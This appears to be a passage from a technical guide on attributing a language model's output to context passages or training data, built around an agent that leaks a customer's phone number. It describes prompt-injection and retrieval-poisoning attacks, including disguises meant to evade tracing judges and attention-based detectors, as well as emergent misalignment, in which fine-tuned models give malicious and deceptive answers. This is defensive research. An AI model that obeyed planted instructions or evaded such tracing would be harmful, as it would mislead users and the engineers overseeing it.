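1. Split the context into *d* pieces, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask *v*, a list of *d* ones and zeros in which each piece has an even chance of staying.
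3. Delete the pieces marked 0 and run one forward pass to get the probability of the recorded output.
4. Convert that probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*).
5. After repeating this with new masks, fit *g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of piece *i*.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of the *d* pieces matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly with *k* log *d*, so a longer context needs few extra masks. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 masks were enough, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 forward passes.

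Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on question answering and news summaries. Deleting the sentences the method ranked highest lowered the probability of the recorded statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning.

The linear fit assumes that the effects of different passages add up, which is wrong if several passages contain the same number. In the table, the number has a probability of 0.80 when the unmasked passages are enough to produce it and 0.02 otherwise. The last column gives the exact average over all masks, before LASSO shrinks it.

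| Passages responsible | Leave-one-out score | Random-mask score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Two, both needed | 5.3 each | 2.6 each |
| Two, either enough | 0 each | 2.6 each |
| Five, any one enough | 0 each | 0.3 each |

With five copies, deleting one makes a difference only if the mask also deletes the other four, which happens in one of every 16 masks on average. A set of 32 masks will contain, on average, only one that deletes all five, so ContextCite can easily miss them all.

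Random masks also give 2.6 whether the leak needs both passages or only one, and Shapley values don't distinguish these cases either. Running leave-one-out on the top few passages tells them apart. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest holding out a few masks and checking whether the fitted weights predict their results.

### Cutting the cost

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out:

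- **Reusing calculations.** A model's internal results for the start of a text don't depend on what follows, so it needs to process the text before the deleted passage only once. This halves the arithmetic in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Testing paragraphs first.** The method deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and then tests only the sentences inside them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
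- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family reads the large model's output and supplies the probabilities. The scores of a model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one.

Together, these made the calculation more than 300 times faster. The small model can also produce a shortlist for the large one to rescore. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with an unusually large effect on the 70-billion-parameter model.

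Liu and colleagues measured success mainly by agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, so even with perfect agreement, duplicated passages would score zero. If B's number appears in two paragraphs, deleting either one changes little, and the method may discard both in its first round.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches in groups and uses scores that can handle duplicate passages. To find the *K* most important passages, it divides the context into slightly more than *K* groups, scores each group, keeps the best *K*, splits those in half and repeats. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, it scores eight groups of 25 in the first round and reaches single passages in the sixth.

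TracLLM sets each passage's final score to the highest of three scores: its leave-one-out score, its score as the only text in the context, and its Shapley value. For the Shapley value, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions. A passage that matters only alongside another contributes nothing when the other is absent, and including those zeros would lower its score.

With exact Shapley values, TracLLM provably finds all the responsible passages when the output appears only if all of them are present, or when it appears if at least one is. *K* must be at least the number of responsible passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two situations or outputs that vary by chance.

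*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) avoids most of the forward passes by using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the internal representation of a later one. A simple score for a passage is the average weight between its tokens and the output's tokens. But most of a passage's weight falls on a few tokens, often punctuation, and when several passages favour the same output, they split the weight.

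AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that rival passages appear together less often. The final score is

αₜ = (1/30) × the sum of passage *t*'s scores in the subsets that contain it.

The AttnTrace experiments compared these methods using Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the context was a document of about 11,000 words with the same misleading instruction inserted five times. In the other, the context was 50 retrieved passages, including planted passages that gave a false answer. Each method returned five passages, and precision is the share of them that were planted.

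| Method | Precision, long document | Seconds | Precision, retrieved passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite (500 masks) | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out does badly because removing one planted passage leaves four others that can produce the same answer. Giving the model each passage alone works almost as well as TracLLM in a small fraction of the time, but only because each planted passage can produce the answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted a single instruction, TracLLM found it 93% of the time, and testing each passage alone found it 84% of the time.

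Attention weights show which passages the model drew on, but not what it would have output without them. They can also be less reliable in some models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simply averaging attention weights worked almost as well as ContextCite on a Llama model but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An engineer who uses AttnTrace should therefore delete the passages it ranks highest and check that the leak stops. In the AttnTrace tests, deleting the top five passages cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

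### Tracing deliberately planted text

An attacker who can add documents to a pipeline's store can plant a false claim or an instruction that changes the answer to a particular question. Some methods start from such an answer and search for the document that caused it.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a traceback method called RAGForensics. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics retrieves the five most relevant passages for the question. A judge model reads the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time, and decides whether the passage, true or not, encourages that answer. RAGForensics removes the passages that the judge flags and retrieves again, because more planted passages may rank just below them. It stops when it has five passages that the judge has not flagged.

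With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly across three question sets and three attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. If errors were independent, a 2.7% false-positive rate would give a question with five clean passages about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. RAGForensics calls the judge at least once per passage.

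The judge checks only whether a passage supports the answer, so it would probably flag B's old ticket even if the number came from the wrong order record. Zhang and colleagues check for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. In the shop's case, if the number appeared again, that would show only that the ticket was not its sole source.

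RAGOrigin, another method for retrieval systems, also scores each passage separately, according to Wang and colleagues. In their comparison, RAGOrigin and RAGForensics did about as well as AttnTrace when each planted passage could produce the answer by itself, but did poorly when several passages produced it together.

A passage may contain mostly useful text and only one planted sentence. RAGCharacter, which Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, designed for this problem, searches for the exact words responsible. During normal operation, it logs the retrieved passages, the full prompt, the answer and the position of each passage in the prompt. After a bad answer, it first hides the answer's words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them and runs the model again. If the bad answer persists, it narrows the search in stages:

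1. Hide up to five passages, one at a time, and keep the one whose absence weakens the bad answer most.
2. Do the same for up to five sentences in that passage.
3. Test up to twelve shorter phrases.
4. Cut the best phrase in half repeatedly, up to six times, as long as hiding the remaining part still suppresses the answer.

This takes roughly 30 model calls, and the method allows three rounds in case the answer depends on several phrases. Because the method edits the logged prompt, not the document store, the retriever can't bring in different passages and confuse the result.

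Cui and Liu illustrate the search with a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. One retrieved passage says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and another says that it is the capital. Both passages mention Sydney, but the model stops giving the wrong answer only when the false claim is hidden. Across two question sets, five attacks and six models, Cui and Liu report that their method had the best balance in their benchmark between finding the planted words and not flagging others.

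The default version investigates an answer only if its text overlaps with a passage in the prompt. It would therefore miss a planted instruction that made the model refuse a request but did not supply the wording of the refusal.

Context attribution always produces a ranking, even when the context is clean, so an engineer also needs a way to decide whether the top passages are malicious. In the AttnTrace experiments, a detector called DataSentinel flagged every long clean context as an attack. When it checked only AttnTrace's top three passages, its false-positive rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks.

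### How the scores hold up

Nearly all of these tests use planted text. Like errors inserted into logs, planted text is usually easier to trace than an ordinary error because someone wrote it to have a strong effect.

The ContextCite experiments show that a planted instruction's rank can depend on how much it changes the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that planted instructions ranked first more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results for three types of attack are about 99%, 90% and 85%. The two lower figures each come from about 20 examples. In one miss, the instruction changed only a detail of an otherwise normal answer and ranked in the top three instead of first.

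Another apparent miss may have been a correct diagnosis. A model refused to summarise an article containing planted text, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the benchmark was probably wrong to label that text as the cause.

There is less evidence on natural errors. When Wang and colleagues applied TracLLM to a well-known case in which Google's AI search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza, it identified the joke comment responsible. They also tested ten wrong answers that differed from the right ones by a single word. Every passage TracLLM returned was planted, but it found only 69% of the planted passages. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT's rankings agreed more closely with sentences that people had marked as important than with the large model's own leave-one-out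 scores. Those sentences support correct answers, however, so the result is only weak evidence about how well AttriBoT traces errors.

Any method that returns a fixed number of passages can miss near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues planted ten copies of an instruction, but TracLLM returned only five passages at a time. They removed those five, ran the model again, and repeated the search until the answer changed. This took 2.11 rounds on average and found 80% of the planted passages. The shop can do the same by removing the top passages and rerunning the model until B's number disappears.

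Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of what remains. If the engineer removes the line that names B from an old ticket, the phone number below it may seem to belong to A, and the model may become more likely to quote it. Removing or replacing whole records is safer for customer data.

Methods that consider passages together work better when the output depends on a combination of passages. Wang and colleagues planted two passages that worked only as a pair. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages in one attack and 36% in another, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. AttnTrace did at least as well on the same attacks. In a harder test, its developers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context. The five passages AttnTrace ranked highest included 77% to 87% of the planted ones, depending on the dataset, and the top ten included 88%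 to 98%.

An attacker who knows about the tracing method can try to evade it. Zhang and colleagues tested two disguises against RAGForensics: adding a claim that the passage would lead to the correct answer, and including the correct answer in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% or above. The disguises were fixed phrases, so an attacker who optimised the text against the judge might evade tracing more often.

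AttnTrace did test its method against planted text optimised both to produce the wrong answer and to receive little attention. The method still ranked that text first every time the attack worked. But the attack lowered the average attention over the whole planted text, while the method scores only the five tokens with the highest attention. We don't know how well it would withstand an attack on that score.

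A model's own report of which passages it used is much easier to manipulate. On one question set, 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited were planted, but this fell to 50% when the planted passages also included an instruction not to cite them.

### A tool output inside a long run

These methods explain the output of one model call, but an agent's later calls depend on its earlier ones. In the planted-instruction version of the leak, the model first requests B's order and later quotes the record. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the log-odds fall for two recorded outputs: the digits in the email and the earlier tool call.

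| Text removed | Fall for the digits | Fall for the lookup of B's order |
|---|---|---|
| B's order record | 5.3 | Not yet in the context |
| Planted line | 0.1 | 6.1 |

Removing the planted line barely affects the digits, because B's record is still there and the email has already introduced a phone number. An engineer who scores only the email will identify the record and miss the help page.

Working backwards is better. The digits lead to B's record, which a tool returned, so the engineer next scores the call that requested it. That call leads to the help page, which no earlier action by the agent produced. If the call had correctly asked for A's order and the tool had returned B's, the search would stop at the tool. If the record came from the session cache, attribution could identify the cached entry, but the engineer would have to test the code to find out why it was there.

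Agents also restate what they read. If the model wrote B's number in its notes after the lookup, deleting the tool's output leaves a copy there, so the tool output's score will be close to zero. The engineer has to remove both, or treat the note as another output and trace its source.

Deleting an early tool output while keeping the later steps can also leave a history that could never have occurred. For example, the agent might use an order number that no longer appears in any earlier step, and the model's probabilities for such a history may not mean much. Replaying the run from that point with a different tool output avoids this, but each test takes many model calls instead of one forward pass. A practical compromise is to use attribution to pick the two or three most likely sources and replay the run only for those.

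Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that read 50 memories at a time, after planting three malicious records in its memory. TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted records, and removing the five passages it ranked highest cut the attacks' success rates from 74–93% to at most 7%. All 50 memories were in the same context, so the experiment didn't test whether TracLLM can trace a cause through several tool calls.

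### What each method needs

All of these methods require the exact context that the model received. Beyond that, they differ in the access they need.

| Method | Access to a model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite | Token probabilities for a given text | None |
| AttriBoT | Token probabilities, from the original model or a smaller relative | Control of the model's cache for the fastest version |
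| TracLLM | Token probabilities, or only text in a less direct version | None |
| AttnTrace | Weights, though an open model can stand in for a closed one | None |
| RAGForensics | Text only | The document store and the retriever |
| RAGCharacter | Text only | A log of where each passage sat in the prompt |

The text-only version of TracLLM has the model write a new answer after each deletion and measures how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the recorded one. The shop's engineer could more simply check whether B's number appears in the new email. As with any re-run, the engineer would need several new emails for each deletion.

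A vendor may return probabilities only for text that its model has just generated, but leave-one-out and ContextCite need the probability of an email that already exists. The shop should check whether its vendor provides this before choosing a method. It should also be cautious if every passage gets a low score, because the context may contain several copies of the number, or the model may be able to produce the number without the context.

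## Estimating which training examples produced a behaviour

If no passage in the context accounts for B's number, the model may have produced it from its weights. The engineer then needs to know which of the fine-tuning tickets the number came from. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a single output, such as the leaked number, or to a general tendency, such as giving out contact details too freely.

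### Retraining and influence functions

The most direct test is to remove one ticket, repeat the fine-tuning and check whether the new model still produces the number. Testing all 50,000 tickets this way would take 50,000 fine-tuning runs, and in practice several times more, because runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models.

An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It starts from the *loss*, *L*(*z*), which is low when the model gives the text *z* a high probability. The *gradient*, ∇*L*(*z*), lists how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters increases slightly. The *Hessian*, *H*, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Sindlinger,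 Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training example *z* on a query *q* as

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples shifts the trained parameters by about *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)/*n*. Multiplying that shift by ∇*L*(*q*) gives the change in the loss on the query. A positive influence therefore predicts that removing *z* would make the query less probable.

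Suppose a model has two parameters. Its Hessian has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the gradient for B's number is (1, 1).

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain dot product with the query's gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by *H*⁻¹ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Influence | 0.5 | 1 |

The plain dot product ranks ticket 1 higher, but the influence function ranks ticket 2 higher. The training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, so the rest of the data constrains that parameter more, and removing ticket 1 shifts it less than the gradient alone suggests.

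A single example usually has a tiny influence. If the training set has 1,000 examples, removing ticket 2 raises the loss on the query by about 0.001, which lowers the query's probability by about 0.1%.

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, where the curvature is positive in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Removing one example at a time also misses the effects of groups. If ten tickets contain B's number, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, just as deleting one of several copies from the context may.

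When a model has memorised a ticket perfectly, its loss and gradient on that ticket are close to zero, so the ticket may get a low score even though it is the source. Scaling all gradients to the same length avoids this problem but introduces other errors.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a billion-parameter model has 10¹⁸ entries and is far too large to store or invert, so all practical methods simplify the formula.

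| Method | How it saves work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly | The correction for curvature |
| TrackStar | Estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary across examples, in separate blocks | The true second derivatives and the interactions between blocks |
| K-FAC | Represents the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices | Interactions between layers and some of those within a layer |
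| Low-rank storage (LoRIF) | Keeps a short summary of each example's gradient | Detail in the gradients |

In the two-parameter example, gradient similarity measured by dot product gives the wrong ticket the higher score. Cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths, gives both tickets a score of 0.71.

K-FAC keeps much more of the curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while K-FAC's two matrices together have about 34 million. A variant called EK-FAC corrects some of K-FAC's approximation error with another pass through the training data.

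LoRIF reduces the storage needed for each example. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compress each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, then keeps two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*, whose outer product approximates that matrix. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. To compare two examples, the method adds up (*u* · *u*′)(*v* · *v*′) over the layers, where *u*′ and *v*′ are the second example's lists.

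Their own version, SimpleLoRIF, also drops the correction for curvature and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the model. It processed a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. Reddy and colleagues argue that gradient similarity is enough because they need only to rank examples, not to estimate the effect of removing each one.

### Linking insecure code to broader harm

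In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. The models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user in the prompt had requested for teaching purposes.

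The source is hard to find in this case because the harmful answers and the training examples have no subject in common. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could still connect them. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to code from two models fine-tuned this way, and computed the gradient of each answer. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by their average similarity to those gradients.

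For a Mistral model, the AUC was 0.865, so a random insecure example scored above a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, it was 0.604. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552 respectively, so the link between insecure examples and harmful answers appeared, or at least grew stronger, with the misalignment. The link also depended on the model, since the AUC fell to 0.247, well below chance, when the fine-tuned Qwen model was used to compute gradients for the Mistral model's harmful answers.

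Part of the separation in this experiment may have little to do with harm. Both models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and a model's gradients can differ between text it has seen and text it has not. Retraining without some of the insecure examples would help to distinguish the effect of harmful content from the effect of having seen the text before.

### Filtering a large fine-tuning dataset

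Reddy and colleagues did retrain models in their second experiment, which built on a finding by He and colleagues that harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety training. In that earlier work, attacks succeeded over 70% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 selected benign examples, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones.

Reddy and colleagues scored every example in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely its gradient matched those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% with the highest scores, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned several models on it. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that can be added to a harmful request to make a model comply. The table gives the average success rate of the attack over three training runs.

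| Model | Full dataset | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall for the Qwen model, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Capability scores stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. Success rates also fell by 3 to 7 percentage points for a second kind of attack, which approaches the harmful request over several turns of conversation.

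The random-removal column makes these results fairly convincing, because it rules out the possibility that any smaller dataset would have done as well. Reddy and colleagues all work for DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so they have a commercial interest in such methods. The results also depend heavily on how much data is removed. For the Llama 1B model, removing 40% of the data left the success rate at 39.0%, slightly higher than before any was removed.

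It is less clear what the removed examples had in common. Among mathematics problems, the filter tended to remove examples in which code had crashed. It also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made largely for safety training, including some plain refusals of harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues describe these patterns as suggestive. An engineer who used the scores to find "the unsafe data" would therefore also collect some examples that teach the model to be safe.

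### Harmful examples with unequal effects

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They scored each example by its influence on the model's harmful answers to 44 unrelated prompts, then removed some of the data and retrained. They averaged each result over 12 training runs with different seeds and data orders.

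The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on successive tenths of the data, misalignment generally fell from the most influential tenth to the least. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential.

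How harmful a training example looked was a weaker guide to its effect on the model than its influence score. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. The influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of the influence ranking.

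The ranking also varied between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. For advice about cars, most models' rankings had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but usually less than OLMo's own scores did. If a shop has no access to its model's gradients and uses an open model instead, the open model probably won't pick out the same tickets.

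### Scoring a trait or an internal state

The usual query is a particular text, and its gradient reflects everything about that text, including its subject and style. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a trait. They find a direction *v* in the model's internal activations that corresponds to, say, malice, and measure how strongly the activations *a*(*x*) for a prompt *x* point that way. The score is then

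influence(*z*, *v*) = ∇[*v* · *a*(*x*)]ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the trait-based method gave high scores to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

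Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. On every dataset, this changed the targeted trait more than removing the examples that ordinary influence functions scored highest. Both methods took roughly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which only measures how far each example's activations point along *v*, took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when the two differed, as with mathematics solutions that contained mistakes.

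On a real dataset of human-written conversations, the simple method did best. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score and a harmfulness score of 0.8. All the harmfulness scores are very low, so the experiment provides little evidence about data that causes serious harm.

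Concept Influence suits questions about a tendency. It would not help trace B's phone number, because we have no reason to expect the model to have a direction for one customer's number.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method that uses internal states differently. It describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how that state should change to produce the first token of the response, both taken from the same layer. A training example's influence score is the cosine similarity between its description and that of the bad output. A second step scores individual tokens in the highest-ranked examples.

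They planted known examples in fine-tuning data and checked whether the method found them.

| What they planted | Planted examples | Clean examples | Share of the top 100 that was planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 | 4,750 | 98–100% |
| Answers changed by a trigger word | 250 | 4,750 | 99.9–100% |
| False facts about silver | 100 | 900 | 94–98% |
| False facts about Canada | 100 | 900 | 88–92% |

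The ranges cover three models. Standard influence functions did far worse on the same tests. For harmful answers, at most 4% of the ten training examples they ranked highest were planted. When a model wrongly gave "Na" as the symbol for silver, the token scores highlighted "Na" in the planted examples.

These results show that RepT is very good at finding training examples of the same kind as the bad output, but not that those examples caused it. Li and colleagues compared RepT only with other gradient-based methods and did not report whether removing the top examples stopped the behaviour. A search for the trigger word or for "Na" might have worked as well. To use RepT on the shop's leak, the engineer would have to treat the digits as the response and the rest of the email as the prompt, because otherwise the gradient would reflect how the model came to write "Dear" rather than the digits.

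### Controlled retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used ordinary text instead of planted examples, and used retraining to check that the model had learned something from it. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on all the text and another without any of the sentences they could find that contained the property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the property.

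| Property | Best share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on a mixed collection of text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

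(Both 51% figures are upper limits that the paper gives for those patterns together.) K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature helps in this setting, though it made little difference in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues.

A sentence without the property can still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". The errors are more worrying for facts. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Another problem was that very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", ranked high. The method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name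 in a short text more weight. The shop's tickets probably include many messages that contain little more than a name or number.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. The models were small, so the results may not carry over exactly to large ones. But the experiment reflects natural training data better than tests with planted examples do, and it suggests that most of the sentences ranked highest for a given fact will not state that fact.

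### Word matching and other simple competitors

Before computing any gradients, an engineer could search the training data for words that appear in the output. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2025, in which BM25, a standard word-matching formula used in search engines, was better than influence methods at finding texts that state a fact.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that such comparisons favoured word matching because the texts that counted as correct shared so many words with the query. They changed names in the training texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that shared words no longer showed which texts were relevant. Twelve of 13 combinations of gradient method and model then found more of the relevant texts in their top 50 than BM25 did. In the main test by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 also did worse on facts than the best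 influence method. That test subtracts the score for a false statement from the score for the true one, so the word-matching score depends on little more than the name of the right country.

The answer therefore depends on whether the source and the output share distinctive words. B's phone number is very distinctive, so the obvious first step is to search the tickets for its digits in every format that customers use. This will probably work better than any gradient method.

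A safety classifier is a simple alternative to training-data attribution for finding harmful examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores below 0.01. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.627, and a method that compares internal states scored 0.989. When the ordinary data also included refusals of harmful requests, their scores fell to 0.372 and 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a safety classifier that works from the text alone, barely changed, going from 0.827 to 0.817.

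A refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same request, and that similarity evidently affects the attribution methods. No method ranked first on every task in the benchmark.

The methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that each kind captures a different notion of influence. Two gradient methods may share the same error, so agreement between them is weak confirmation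 that a ticket was the source.

### What happens after removing the flagged examples

Removing a source should reduce the behaviour it caused, but retraining experiments often find a smaller reduction than expected from the scores. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of the bad advice, about eight-ninths of the misalignment remained. Their other results suggest that the remaining 80% was far more than enough to produce it, since training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The same problem arises when a number appears in both a ticket and the cache, but here there are thousands of sufficient sources instead of two.

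A model can also still get a fact right after it is retrained without the sentences that support it. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported right. After they removed the supporting sentences and retrained, the model got only 261 of those 660 wrong. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts.

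In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested removing training examples. They studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. For each of four models, they used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples expected to encourage declining the most and the 2.5% expected to discourage it the most. One example in the encouraging group was a refusal to provide a social security number for Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*.

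Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and varying the weight did not produce a consistent trend. Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the responses to either decline or answer. Rewriting the responses changed the models' behaviour much more, and it worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

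Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that influence functions find useful places to intervene. That is a fair reading for a developer who wants to change a model, but it is less helpful to an investigator, because a rewritten example teaches the model something new. Deletion is the relevant test of where a behaviour came from, and the influence scores did poorly on it.

Removal has worked better when the behaviour depends on few examples. In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, which had fewer than 100 unsafe examples, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining the model made it safer. A leaked phone number that appears in only two or three tickets is closer to this case than to emergent misalignment.

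The opposite test is to train a model on the flagged data and see whether the behaviour appears. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this with text from the web. They identified internal features that made models misaligned when artificially strengthened, then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. The web documents stood in for the models' training data, which is not public.

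Fine-tuning on the documents, lightly cleaned and arranged as answers to prompts, produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues then had a model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent. For the same model, pairs based on random documents produced 4.0%. Both the subject of the documents and the form or wording of the text therefore affected the result, so a list of documents about villains does not by itself explain why a model behaves like one.

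### Traits without visible signs in the data

Sometimes the training examples may contain nothing that a reader could connect to the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest, and it also came to prefer owls. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, and largely disappeared when they came from different base models. Vetter and colleagues note that some researchers regard emergent misalignment as a form of this process.

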